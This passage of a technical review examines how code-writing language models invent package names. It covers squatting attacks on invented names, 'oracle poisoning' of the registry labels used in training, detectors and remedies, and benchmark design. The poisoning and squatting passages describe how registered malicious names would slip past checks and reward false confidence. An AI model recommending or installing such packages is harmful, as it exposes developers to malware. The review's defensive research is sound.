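With 53 registrations, an attacker would get about 19 times as many mentions past the check as in the first case. Someone choosing at random from the names that not all models share would need over 700 registrations to match that. The middle row is probably too high, since PyPI's rules may block the most frequent names first. Only one of the 104 names had been registered by November 2026, so there is also no sign that anyone has tried this. Still, a low average rate of squatting gives little reassurance when registering a few dozen names could get so many more mentions past the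 check.

### Names that used to carry malware

Churilov found that models suggest at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before his tests in April 2026. Thirteen are on npm, which replaced the malicious packages with its own placeholders. The other ten are names of deleted PyPI packages that the OSV database lists as malicious.

A registry check now passes the npm names, because a placeholder is a registered package, though installing one would do no harm. It rejects the PyPI names unless someone registers them again. While the malware was online, the check would have passed all 23 names.

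The finding doesn't show that the attackers got the names from models. Some may have been imitations of popular packages, and models may produce them because they sound right. The names may also have appeared in old code in the models' training data. They don't raise Churilov's hallucination rates, since he counted npm's placeholders as existing packages and couldn't date the deleted ones. A model can therefore have a low rate and still recommend a name that belonged to malware last year. Checking OSV as well as the registry would catch such names, but only after somebody has reported them.

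### Poisoned labels

Training methods often take their labels from the same registry list. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) warn of "oracle poisoning" in *LLM Ghostbusters*, the paper that introduced Adaptive Unlearning. If an attacker registers an invented package name before the developers copy PyPI's list, the training program labels it as real. Training then makes the model more likely to write that name, and nothing in the process reveals the mistake.

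Confidence training has the same weakness. Suppose a model is rightly suspicious of a squatted name and gives it a 30% chance of being real. Under the reward 1 − (y − c)², this is what it earns:

| Label for the squatted name | Reward for stating 30% | Reward for stating 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Invented (y = 0) | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Real, because the list contains it (y = 1) | 0.51 | almost 1 |

With the poisoned label, training rewards the model more when it stops expressing suspicion. A test that uses the same list would count this change as better calibration. Only a small share of labels would be wrong, but they could include the names that the model repeats most, and training would reinforce those names repeatedly.

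*LLM Ghostbusters* recommends training on a copy of the registry that has been audited for packages attackers registered under names that models invented. A date limit like BOUND's is not enough by itself. If models invented a name in 2024 and an attacker registered it in 2025, the name would pass the limit for any model trained later.

The audit can be small. Developers could record every package name their earlier models invented and, if someone later registers one, set it aside until a person has reviewed the package. In Churilov's study, that would have meant reviewing 25 of the 2,282 invented names.

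### A detector with a prior for each warning sign

Two recent detectors look beyond existence by examining what PyPI records about a package. The one by Hillah and colleagues, from June 2026, starts with a prior, a probability it assumes before seeing any results, for each warning sign:

| What the detector finds | Starting probability of a bad import | Weight, in past cases |
|---|---|---|
| No such package | 98% | 100 |
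| No such package, but a registered name one edit away | 99% | 100 |
| The lookup failed | 50% | 2 |
| First registered in the past 180 days, only one release | 40% | 10 |
| First registered in the past 180 days, no author given | 30% | 10 |
| First registered in the past 180 days, summary empty or one word | 25% | 10 |

If a registered package shows several of these signs, the detector uses the highest of their probabilities instead of multiplying them, because the signs all depend on the package being new.

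The weights determine how fast the detector learns. Each prior works like a record of α correct alarms and β false ones. After reviewers confirm s more alarms and reject f, the probability becomes

P = (α + s) / (α + β + s + f)

The rule about missing authors starts with α = 3 and β = 7, which gives 30%. One false alarm lowers that to 3/11, or 27%, and 20 false alarms lower it to 10% (the paper says 13%). The starting values for the last three rules are the researchers' own judgement, so the researchers gave them little weight, and a few dozen reviewed cases would outweigh them.

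The researchers tested the detector on 1,734 Python answers from six models. Of these, 1,134 answered ordinary programming tasks, and none contained an unregistered import once they had matched module names to packages. The other 600 answered prompts that named obscure or invented libraries. With registry lookups alone, the detector flagged 225 answers, 95.6% of them correctly. It caught 88.1% of the 244 answers with an unregistered import.

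The rules for registered packages added ten flags, all at 30%. They involved two packages, pyzenith and chartcraft, which the prompts had asked for by name. Both were less than six months old and listed no author, though pyzenith had already had 18 releases. Neither had a malware record in May 2026, and Hillah and colleagues stress that both may be legitimate new projects.

The calibration results can't show whether 30% was a sensible confidence level. Hillah and colleagues define a bad import as one that is nonexistent or registered by an attacker, but their labels count only the nonexistent ones. A flag on a registered package is therefore counted as wrong even if the package is malicious, so the ideal confidence for the ten flags under these labels would be zero. The gap of 0.30 on ten of the 235 flags adds about 0.013 to the expected calibration error, which explains its rise from 0.016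 to 0.029. The low figures show that the detector is well calibrated about missing packages, which a lookup can already identify.

### Half of the flagged names were registered

*Names Can Hurt*, from August 2026, uses a lookup followed by a classifier. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It uses ten features of a package, such as the length of its name, the name's similarity to popular names, the number of maintainers and whether PyPI links to a GitHub page.

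In 385 runs with two Llama models, the system judged 823 package mentions and flagged 179. Of those, 89 used names missing from PyPI and 90 used registered names. The paper concludes that about half of the invented recommendations already exist on PyPI as squatted names or poor imitations, and that a lookup alone would miss them.

Most of the 90 are probably just module names that the system treated as package names. `pil` accounts for 36 of them, `faiss` for ten, and `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage` together for another eight. All six are module names of well-known projects, so a model that writes `import faiss` has written correct code. The system translates a module name into a package name only when PyPI has no package under the module name. Somebody has registered `pil`, so the system doesn't translate it to Pillow.

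The researchers chose this order because, if the system translated names first, an attacker could register a module name and the check would approve the genuine package instead of examining the attacker's. The warnings are also useful, since a developer who installs `pil` gets the wrong thing. But they don't show that attackers have claimed half of the names models invent. The other 36 flags could include some squatted names, but the researchers did not inspect them all, and one of the names, taskgraph, belongs to a Mozilla project.

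The number of maintainers and the GitHub link accounted for 82% of the classifier's decisions, and a hand-written rule using only these two did just as well. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.99 for the rule and 0.98 for the classifier. These scores come from test sets with only 2 to 12 invented names per model. An unregistered name has neither maintainers nor a link, so the scores may also partly reflect whether the package exists, which the existence check already tests.

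### False alarms on honest packages

Both detectors treat newness and sparse documentation as warning signs, but many legitimate packages have both in their first months. *Names Can Hurt* acknowledges that its classifier systematically misjudges new legitimate packages. These packages may not have a GitHub link yet, and they are missing from the classifier's fixed list of 15,000 popular names. The number of maintainers helps little, because PyPI's public interface reports it as zero for most projects.

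A missing author, which Hillah and colleagues' detector looks for, is also a weak sign. Current Python packaging tools often store the author's name with the email address in another field, leaving the author field empty. An attacker can fill in an author, write a longer summary and publish a second release in a few minutes.

Neither study measured false alarms on a sample of new, legitimate packages. Hillah and colleagues' extra rules raised no false alarms on the 1,134 answers to ordinary tasks, but those tasks use established libraries, so little in them could trigger the rules.

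Even a small false-alarm rate matters because squatted names are so rare. In the first case above, 40 squatted mentions pass the registry check along with 96,000 real ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the squatted mentions and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. It raises 36 correct alarms and 960 false ones, so fewer than 4% of its alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, it could flag only about one in 2,700 real mentions. Against the attacker with 53 well-chosen names, 42% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

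A suspicious record is therefore a better reason to pause than to refuse. Hillah and colleagues suggest that a company could send packages above 20% to a reviewer and block only those above 90%. Under that policy, the company would review a new package without an author and block an unregistered one.

### Age, downloads and signatures

A package's age is harder to fake than its description. If a package has been public for years, security companies and users have had time to find malware in it. But age doesn't show whether it is the right package. Ecosyste.ms' *Projects*, a catalogue of open-source software, lists tabula's latest release as more than 13 years old.

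A high download count doesn't show that a package is safe either. The package tabula had 32,992 downloads in a month, some presumably by people who wanted tabula-py. The more often models recommend a squatted name, the more downloads it gets, so a high count can be a sign that the attack is working. Lanyado's empty huggingface-cli package would have passed many popularity tests. Spracklen and colleagues consider a curated list of popular packages more effective than the full registry, but call it "blunt and reactive", since someone has to keep verifying and updating it.

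The company can also use age to set a waiting period, refusing anything published in, say, the past week to give others time to report malware. This should work well against attackers in a hurry, but a patient attacker can register the name early and wait. It also delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes exceptions.

The waiting period before a package can be installed has to restart with every release. Hyrax (2026) describes the Mastra attack, in which the malicious version of a dependency appeared 19 hours after the first version. A tool that had approved the first version and stored only the package's name would have let the malicious one through. The same applies to litellm's bad release.

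Signed provenance is a verifiable record of where a file came from. For example, PyPI shows that an automated workflow in the GitHub repository elohmeier/tabula-java published the file for the package tabula-java. If someone steals a maintainer's password and uploads a file from elsewhere, the record will be missing or name a different source. But an attacker can create a repository and sign malware from it. The signature is useful only to someone who knows which repository to expect, and it doesn't show whether the model should have recommended tabula-java or tabula-py. A missing signature proves little, since older packages such as tabula have none.

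### What the model should be confident about

The three questions correspond to three probabilities:

P(safe) = P(registered) × P(right package | registered) × P(benign | registered and right package)

A lookup settles whether a package exists. Malware scans, waiting periods and provenance help determine whether it is safe, which a model can hardly predict from its training data because anyone with upload access can add new code after training ends. The model is most useful for estimating whether the package is the one the developer needs, because it has the developer's request and may have learned which package does that job.

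If the model's confidence refers only to whether a package exists, a successful lookup overrides it. A model that was 30% sure a squatted name existed becomes 100% sure, and the user loses a warning they needed. If the confidence refers to whether this is the right package, some doubt remains after the lookup.

How much survives depends on the attackers. Suppose the model is 30% sure that a name belongs to the package it means, and has otherwise invented it. The lookup then finds a package. If 1% of invented mentions carry squatted names, the chance that the model invented this one falls from 70% to

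0.70 × 0.01 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 2.3%

If attackers hold the 53 shared names, the share is 19% and the chance is still 31%. A lookup removes nearly all doubt when squatting is occasional, but when attackers hold a well-chosen set of names, an agent should stop and examine the package even though it exists.

The model should therefore estimate the probability that the name installs the package the answer describes and that this package does what the code needs. By this standard, tabula is correct for formatting text tables and wrong for reading PDFs. A squatted name is wrong regardless of what the attacker has uploaded. A legitimate package published last week may get a low probability because it wasn't in the model's training data, and the agent can then read its documentation before deciding whether to install it.

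These labels take more work to produce than a lookup, but a program can produce many of them. On an isolated machine, it can install the named package from an audited copy of the registry and run the model's code. For example, `from tabula import read_pdf` fails immediately if the wrong tabula is installed.

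## How checks and training compare on the same models

Anyone choosing between a registry check, retraining and confidence training would like to know how far each one reduces invented names. Comparing rates from different papers doesn't work, because a model's rate depends heavily on the test. Four studies measured how often DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, an open model from 2023, names nonexistent Python packages without any remedy:

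| Study | Invented names | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 8.4% | tasks that a second model kept generating |
| Djire and colleagues | 12.6% | requests based on 1,000 popular packages |
| Spracklen and colleagues | 16.1% | Stack Overflow questions and requests based on popular packages |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues | 44.1% | only requests that had usually led to an invented name |

Liu, Zhao and colleagues used BOUND to reduce the model's package hallucination rate on new prompts to 17.1%. This is still higher than the rates in the other three studies before any remedy, mainly because Liu, Zhao and colleagues kept only the hardest prompts.

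The measured rate of invented packages also depends on the temperature, how researchers extract package names, and whether they count Python's own modules as invented. Rechecking the same answers against the live registries lowered Churilov's rates by about a fifth.

Percentage reductions are not comparable either. A remedy that removes only the package names that a model invents occasionally will do well on a test made up mostly of those names, and badly on one made up mostly of names the model invents every time. A fair ranking requires testing several remedies on the same model, with the same prompts and counting method.

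### Three remedies on two older models

Spracklen and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind, on DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B, both from 2023. DeepSeek had been among the best open models in their main test and CodeLlama among the worst. The researchers tried three remedies, first separately and then together.

For RAG, they had a Llama 2 model write questions that each of the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages could help answer. This gave them 65,000 statements, each matching a package to a topic it could answer questions about. They added the five closest statements to each prompt.

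In self-refinement, a model checks its own answer. After the model listed its packages, the researchers asked it whether the packages were valid. If it rejected one, they told it to answer again without using that name, for up to five rounds. The method doesn't use a registry, so it depends on how well the model can judge which names are valid.

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of good answers. The researchers took the package lists from their main experiment, along with the prompts or code they belonged to, and removed the invented packages. That left 560,000 examples.

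These are the shares of package names that were invented:

| Model | No remedy | RAG | Self-refinement | Fine-tuning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder | 16.14% | 12.24% | 13.04% | 2.66% | 2.40% |
| CodeLlama | 26.28% | 13.40% | 25.51% | 10.27% | 9.32% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in the rate of nonexistent packages, and adding the other two remedies lowered it by less than one further percentage point. Self-refinement hardly helped CodeLlama, which calls most package names valid when asked.

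But fine-tuning also halved DeepSeek's score on the HumanEval coding benchmark, from 51.4% to 25.3%, and lowered CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Liu and colleagues report a similar loss for DeepSeek (from 72.6% to 45.7%) but a much larger one for CodeLlama (from 18.3% to 4.3%). Few developers would accept an assistant that solves half as many problems, even if it invents fewer packages.

The reduction may also overstate the benefit of fine-tuning. The training examples came from answers to the main experiment's prompts, and Spracklen and colleagues don't mention setting any prompts aside for the test. They may therefore have tested the fine-tuned models on the same tasks they used for training.

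### The same remedies in later tests

Liu, Zhao and colleagues did separate training prompts from new ones when they compared BOUND with fine-tuning and self-refinement. These are the average shares of invented names for their three models, from 2023 to 2025:

| Remedy | Prompts used for training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 44.2% |
| Self-refinement | 29.4% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning | 13.8% | 27.5% |
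| BOUND | 9.0% | 15.3% |

Self-refinement involves no training, so it should work about as well on new prompts. If it does, fine-tuning's lead shrinks from 16 percentage points to about two. But the researchers fine-tuned each model on only 50 prompts at a time, and more examples might have helped it handle new tasks.

After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 invented no packages when the researchers asked for install commands, but they almost never named a real one either. The hallucination rate doesn't show this side effect. BOUND is the better form of training in this comparison, and it took 11 seconds per case, compared with 25 for self-refinement.

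Studies differ on whether RAG or self-refinement works better. RAG worked better for both models that Spracklen and colleagues tested, but self-refinement worked better for four of the five that Liu and colleagues tested. For CodeLlama, one of those four, the hallucination rate fell from 6.27% to 5.94% with RAG and to 3.98% with self-refinement, though self-refinement also halved the number of packages the model named. With both methods, the rate fell to 1.30%, but the model named 231 packages instead of 1,004.

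In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, self-refinement lowered the hallucination rates of three open models by 2.2 to 3.3 percentage points, from around 20%. RAG lowered two of the rates by 1.0 and 1.9 points and raised the third slightly.

The only direct comparison between a registry-based check and training comes from Liu and colleagues. On the Python prompts of Spracklen and colleagues, the two models had package hallucination rates of 2.66% and 10.27% after fine-tuning, and zero with PackMonitor. The fine-tuning rates match the published ones exactly, so Liu and colleagues may have copied them. PackMonitor was bound to have the lower rate because its design rules out unlisted names. The comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning or PackMonitor led to more suitable recommendations.

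### Seven defences on eight small models

Djire and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using the eight small models and four programming languages described earlier. They tested seven defences that work without retraining, repeated each test three times, and kept each defence's settings the same for all models. Other settings might have produced a different ranking.

Besides RAG and self-refinement, they tested five ways of choosing the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. Nudging uses another model from the same family to choose the token when the first model gives none a probability of at least 40%. The other three (contrastive decoding, DoLa and ALCD) favour tokens that score higher in the model's predictions than in those of a weaker model or an earlier layer.

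The table shows the average share of invented names across the eight models. The last column covers prompts that asked the model to use a planted name.

| Defence | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust | All four | Planted names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% | 29.7% | 73.2% |
| RAG | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 59.3% |
| Self-refinement | 19.0% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% | 25.6% | 59.9% |
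| Greedy decoding | 19.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 25.6% | 74.7% |
| Nudging | 18.9% | 18.5% | 33.0% | 35.7% | 26.5% | 73.8% |

The remaining three methods did no better on ordinary prompts than the unmodified model. DoLa was the worst, averaging 38.0%, mostly because it failed badly on the two DeepSeek models.

RAG had the lowest average rate by a wide margin, even though it raised the JavaScript rate by 12.7 points. It made seven of the eight models worse in JavaScript, and the smallest Gemma model's rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. Djire and colleagues suspect that their npm index or search settings caused the increase, so the problem may be specific to their set-up.

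The paper's full results show that RAG reduced the rate in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and language, and had the lowest rate of any defence in 19. The body of the paper also gives the figure of 19, but the abstract puts the number of combinations with a reduced rate at 18.

When prompts contained planted names, RAG or self-refinement had the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations. RAG generally worked better for weaker models and self-refinement for stronger ones. RAG helped in JavaScript and made Rust worse, the reverse of its effect on ordinary prompts. The best single result was for Gemma 3 4B in Python, where RAG cut the rate from 77.2% to 11.4%.

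With every defence, more than half of the packages the models named were still invented, on average. Retrieved descriptions give a model better options, but it can still follow the user's instruction. The researchers had confirmed that the planted Python and JavaScript names were missing from PyPI and npm, so a registry lookup at that time would have rejected all of them.

### Whether the packages are useful

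A model can lower its hallucination rate by recommending fewer packages or irrelevant ones. Djire and colleagues therefore also measured "package utility". They had written each request from the description of one real package, so they built a reference set from that package and those with the most similar descriptions. Precision P is the share of the model's packages that are in the set, and recall R is the share of the set that the model names. The score combines the two:

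utility = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If the set has five packages and the model names four, two of which are in the set, then P is 50%, R is 40% and the score is 44%.

Greedy decoding scored highest with every reference set, followed by self-refinement. The researchers don't seem to have scored RAG, the defence with the lowest hallucination rate, so its usefulness is unknown. It may have steered models towards packages that exist but don't help.

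The scores were low, and the average fell from 15.5% to 4.3% as the set grew from one package to ten. Much of this comes from how the scores are calculated. A model that names three packages can't reach more than 30% recall on a set of ten. A package the task needs for a different purpose, such as charting the results, also counts as useless if its description isn't similar.

When the models wrote full programs instead of package lists, self-refinement increased the number of both real and invented packages. BOUND also helped much less with code than with lists, so the rankings above may not hold for the requests developers make most often.

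### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to compare a leading coding agent that looks up package names with a model trained to report its uncertainty. *LLM Ghostbusters* compares Adaptive Unlearning only with other kinds of training. Hillah and colleagues compare versions of a detector that works outside the model. The tests described above used models with at most 8 billion parameters, none of which had been trained for calibration.

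The closest experiment concerns cloud services, in a study by Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*. They gave models from 2023–24 a total of 622 tasks, each of which required a specific API call, a command that makes a service such as Amazon's do something. Models often invented calls that were rare in public code. These are the shares of valid calls for GPT-4o:

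| When the model received documentation | Common calls | Rare calls | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.66% | 38.58% | 66.40% |
| Always | 54.63% | 47.94% | 51.45% |
| If the call was not in the index, or confidence was below 80% | 94.15% | 55.43% | 74.60% |

Confidence here was the lowest probability the model gave to any token in the call's name. Always supplying documentation did harm because the researchers had set the search to find the right page only half the time, and the wrong pages misled the model. The selective version supplied documentation for 3% of common calls and 51% of rare ones. It improved the results of all five models by 7 to 16 percentage points.

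As with packages, a lookup alone misses calls that exist but are wrong for the task. Checking the model's confidence as well can catch some of them. Jain and colleagues report results for the lookup alone only on a small model, and for the lookup combined with confidence only on larger models, so their results don't show how much confidence contributed.

The study supports using a model's uncertainty to decide when to retrieve package descriptions, since irrelevant descriptions can mislead it. The study gives no reason to limit registry lookups, which return a yes or no and add no misleading text to the prompt.

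### What confidence adds to a lookup

Whether a lookup is worthwhile depends on its cost k and on the loss L that it prevents if the name is invented. If q is the model's calibrated probability that the name is real, skipping the lookup costs (1 − q)L on average. The assistant should therefore look the name up whenever

(1 − q) × L > k, which is the same as q < 1 − k/L

If a lookup takes a tenth of a second and a failed installation wastes a minute, the assistant should skip the lookup only when its confidence that the package exists is above 1 − 0.1/60, or 99.8%. This holds even without attackers, and each skipped lookup would save only a tenth of a second.

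The cost of malware might seem to raise the threshold further, but a plain lookup doesn't prevent that loss, because a squatted name is registered and passes. Catching it takes a slower check, for example by a person who spends ten minutes examining the package. Let s be the share of invented mentions that carry squatted names. After a successful lookup, the review is worthwhile whenever

(1 − q) × s × L > k × (q + (1 − q) × s)

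Here k is the time a review takes and L is the time it takes to clean up the malware. The term in brackets is the chance that the name is registered, since only registered names reach the reviewer. The next table assumes that L is 100 hours, that every squatted name carries malware and that the reviewer always notices it. The 1% is the earlier estimate for occasional squatting, and the 19% is the earlier estimate for an attacker who holds the 53 open names that all of Churilov's models invented.

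| Check | Time | Worth doing if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | 0.1 seconds | 99.8% |
| Review, 1% of invented mentions squatted | 10 minutes | 86% |
| Review, 19% of invented mentions squatted | 10 minutes | 99.1% |

The model's confidence is therefore most useful for deciding which registered packages to inspect further. Take 10,000 package mentions, of which 400 are invented, including four whose names have been squatted. A registry lookup removes the other 396, leaving the four squatted names among 9,600 real ones. Suppose the model doubts 90% of invented names and 10% of real ones, as in the earlier example based on GPT-4 Turbo.

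| What people review after the lookup | Reviews | Time spent | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every package | 9,604 | 1,601 hours | 400 hours |
| Only packages the model doubts | 964 | 161 hours | 360 hours |

Reviewing every package costs four times as much as it saves, while reviewing only the doubtful ones saves more than twice what it costs. The real advantage of selective review is probably smaller, because a company can approve a common package like numpy once and never review it again, which removes most of the reviews without any help from the model. An AI agent might also do a first review in seconds, which would leave less reason to be selective. And if models are confident about the invented names they repeat most, selective review will miss the ones that attackers most want.

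The model's confidence might also help when the assistant can't reach a registry. The assistant can still check a stored list, so confidence matters mainly when there is no list or the package is newer than the list. The model may well be too old to know about those newer packages either.

Private registries are a similar case. An assistant with access can look up the name. Without access, the model should have low confidence in nearly all of the company's own packages, because it never saw them in training. Low confidence is a good reason to ask the developer, but it doesn't show whether a private package is real or invented. Squatted names are a stronger argument for confidence training than either of these cases.

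### Agents that skip the lookup

The cost argument assumes that the agent looks up a package whenever the lookup is worthwhile. An agent that skipped package lookups at random 32% of the time, as often as Cursor CLI skipped searches in the repository tests by Spira and colleagues, would leave about 13 of every 40 invented names unchecked. If it also looked up every name it doubted, and it doubted 90% of the invented ones, it would leave only about one of the 40 unchecked.

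But agents don't seem to search in proportion to their doubt. In the same tests, Gemini 3 Flash hardly ever searched when asked to print a download command, although nearly all its answers were wrong. A model that searched when in doubt would have searched almost every time. Training it to state a probability wouldn't fix this unless a low probability also triggered a search.

That trigger requires a program that can read the model's confidence and stop a command, and such a program can just as easily query the registry. Bagmar and Saraf's gate, for instance, checks every `pip install` command whether or not the agent has doubts. It flags packages first published in the past 30 days and returns its warnings to the agent, which can pass them on to the user. *Names Can Hurt* likewise puts the check in the software around the model.

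When a program checks whether packages exist, the model's confidence adds little to that check and is useful mainly for judging registered packages. Confidence could matter more to people without such a program. A developer who copies a command from a chat window or runs an open model with basic software gets no warning other than the model's doubt.

Retraining also protects these users, and *LLM Ghostbusters* gives this as a main argument for Adaptive Unlearning. The paper adds that filtering names afterwards causes a delay, and that a model asked to answer again may invent another name. It does not present retraining as a replacement for outside checks. For someone who has no check and doesn't read warnings, a model that invents fewer names is safer than one that only warns that a name may not exist.

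## How to benchmark the risk

Published rates of invented package names depend on which names the researchers count as invented, whether they divide by package mentions or by responses, and which prompts they use. Most studies also score each name only as right or wrong, so they can't show whether a model was less confident in the names it invented.

### Standard-library modules and import names

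A program that looks up every name on PyPI will count Python's own modules, such as `math` and `json`, as invented unless it has a list of them. Djire and colleagues scored the same answers with and without such a list. Leaving it out raised the measured rate of invented names by 2.8 to 9.4 percentage points for Python, depending on the defence tested, and by 1.6 to 2.5 points for Ruby.

The correction can also change which defence looks better. With the list, self-refinement (19.0%) and greedy decoding (19.3%) were practically equal in Python. Without it, greedy decoding (27.4%) appeared to be one percentage point better than self-refinement (28.4%).

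We can't subtract nine points from every older Python rate, because some programs filter out standard-library modules. Churilov checked his list of invented names for such modules and found none.

Import names mattered much more in his data. By the method of his earlier versions, the five models had 7,955 invented mentions. Version 4 counts 6,363, a fifth fewer. Adding up his corrections for all five models shows where the difference comes from:

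| Why Churilov removed the mention | Mentions | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct import of a real package with a different name | 906 | 57% |
| No registry would accept the name | 305 | 19% |
| The package already existed when the model named it | 299 | 19% |
| Status unclear, or another reason | 82 | 5% |

The third row mostly shows the effect of replacing package lists from 2025 with live lookups. That change alone would have removed only about 4% of the mentions of invented packages.

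Churilov counts a module name as an error if it appeared in any install command, because the command could fetch the wrong package. A benchmark should therefore record where each name appeared.

### Dating the labels

Researchers also disagree about when a package must have existed to count as real. Krishna and colleagues count a package as invented if it first appeared after the model's training data ended, as does BOUND. Churilov asks whether the package existed when the model named it. A later lookup alone would have missed the 25 invented names in his study that somebody has since registered.

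He used two lookup services for each registry and repeated both lookups at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all four lookups found nothing. If the services disagreed or failed, he marked the name as unknown. For registered names, he compared the package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. Of the 2,464 names he checked, 21 remained unknown.

Hillah and colleagues treated a package name as real whenever the lookup failed. This avoids labeling real packages as invented, but a network fault could cause invented names to be counted as real.

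### Mentions, responses and refusals

Refusals lower a model's rate per response but not its rate per mention. To adjust for this, the last column below divides Churilov's rate per response by the share of prompts for which the model returned usable code.

| Model | Declined or no usable code | Invented, per mention | Invented, per response | Invented, per usable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
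| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini is worst per mention, best per response and third per usable response. Even the last column may be unfair, because a model may have declined the prompts where it would have made the most mistakes. Researchers could avoid this by comparing models only on prompts that all of them answered and reporting refusals separately.

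Long lists of packages cause a similar problem, so Djire and colleagues also calculated a rate for each prompt and averaged those rates, counting a response without packages as 0%. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B did much worse than Llama 3.1 8B per mention (39.2% against 29.7%) but better when averaged over prompts (21.9% against 26.5%). DeepSeek Coder had named far fewer packages in total.

A benchmark should publish the rate of nonexistent packages per mention, so developers know how far to trust a name, and the rate per response, so they know how often to expect a problem. It should also publish the number of packages per response.

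### Which requests the prompts represent

| Kind of prompt | Real situation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from developers | Someone needs help with a specific problem | Popular questions are old, public and often need no package |
| Synthetic tasks | Someone describes a function without knowing which package provides it | The wording may be unnatural |
| Planted names with solvable controls | Someone misremembers a name or copies it from a bad source | They don't show how often a model invents names unprompted |
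| Automated search for failures | A safety team or an attacker looks for a model's weak points | The results don't give an everyday rate |

Researchers can write synthetic tasks in any number and for any language. But if they base them on package descriptions, as Djire and colleagues did, every task has a suitable package. Djire and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has compared their tasks with real developer requests.

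Tasks that point the model to well-known libraries, like the ordinary tasks Hillah and colleagues used, are too easy. Nearly every model would get a perfect score on a benchmark containing only such tasks.

A benchmark that plants the names of nonexistent packages needs solvable tasks as controls, like those in *Refusing the Impossible*, because a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything. The study found that the choice of prompt explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of model explained only 15%. A benchmark with a dozen planted names may therefore mainly measure how convincing those names are.

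Developers also make typos and ask for the newest tools. *Library Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code* (Twist et al., 2025) studied such queries and found that misspellings and requests with future dates trigger invented imports, according to *Refusing the Impossible*. A benchmark should include both, since neither requires an attacker or an unusual user.

### Searching for failures with HFuzzer

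Fuzzing is a way of testing software by feeding it large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HFUZZER*, applied it to package names. Their tool, HFuzzer, uses one model to write coding tasks and tests another model on them:

1. The tester model reads the descriptions of 100 popular Python packages and splits each into phrases for what the package works on, what it does and any further detail.
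2. HFuzzer picks one phrase of each kind at random, and the tester model turns them into a coding task.
3. The target model writes the code. HFuzzer then asks it how to install the packages the code uses.
4. HFuzzer looks up the packages and makes the phrases it has just used less likely to come up again. The reduction is smaller if they led to new invented names.
5. If the task produced an invented name, HFuzzer extracts new phrases from it and adds them to the collection.

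Zhao and colleagues tried nine models, all from 2023–24, in both roles. In runs of 1,000 rounds, HFuzzer found on average 2.6 times as many unique invented package names as a fuzzer that rewrites existing tasks. The share of responses with an invented name ranged from 0.26% for GPT-4o to 16.47% for Mistral 7B.

These percentages don't estimate everyday risk. HFuzzer is designed to find many different mistakes, so it moves away from phrases it has already used, even if they would keep producing the same invented name. Qwen2.5-Coder's low rate of 0.66% is also misleading, because the model often refused tasks that other models answered. Liu and colleagues used HFuzzer alongside a fixed set of prompts because HFuzzer can keep finding names that the fixed set would miss.

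A longer search of 10,000 rounds found 46 invented names from GPT-4o. In 34 cases the code was correct and only the install command was wrong, often because GPT-4o gave a module name as the package name. A benchmark that checks only import statements would miss these mistakes.

In 12 of the 46 cases, GPT-4o's code included a comment labeling the package as a placeholder or an assumption, but GPT-4o still included the package name when HFuzzer prompted it for the install command. A benchmark should therefore follow each answer through to installation.

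Zhao and colleagues also repeated the search with packages released after the models' training data ended. Across all nine tester models' runs, HFuzzer found 65% more invented names in total from Llama 3.1 8B and 51% more from Mistral 7B. Some of these may be real packages, because the researchers count anything registered after that date as invented.

### A benchmark that records confidence

None of these tests requires the model to estimate how likely each package is to exist. *Refusing the Impossible* records hedged compliance but no probabilities, and Hillah and colleagues report calibration scores for a detector outside the model.

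A benchmark for calibration could ask for a probability with every package, before the model gives or runs an install command. The probability should refer to the whole recommendation, not just to whether the name is registered. The benchmark would then use these labels:

| Label | Meaning | Truth value y |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | The package existed when the model answered, and the code works with it | 1 |
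| Unsuitable | The name belongs to a different package or one that can't do the job | 0 |
| Squatted | Somebody registered the name after a model had invented it | 0 |
| Unregistered | Two independent lookups found no package | 0 |
| Unknown | The lookups disagreed or failed | left out, but counted |

Each label needs a date. Packages that exist but don't suit the task need their own label, because they would pass a check that only looks up the name. In *Refusing the Impossible*, MiniMax-M2.7 recommended pywfm for reading oscilloscope files, but the pywfm package on PyPI is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015.

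Few squatted package names are known, and installing those packages may be dangerous. Evaluators could simulate squatting by copying the registry to an isolated machine and adding harmless packages under names that models have invented. A lookup in the copy would find these packages, just as it would after a real attack, and nobody would have to register anything publicly.

The tasks should fall into groups with separate results:

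- ordinary tasks that well-known packages can solve
- tasks that call for packages published after the training of every tested model ended
- tasks for which no package exists
- planted names, each with a solvable control

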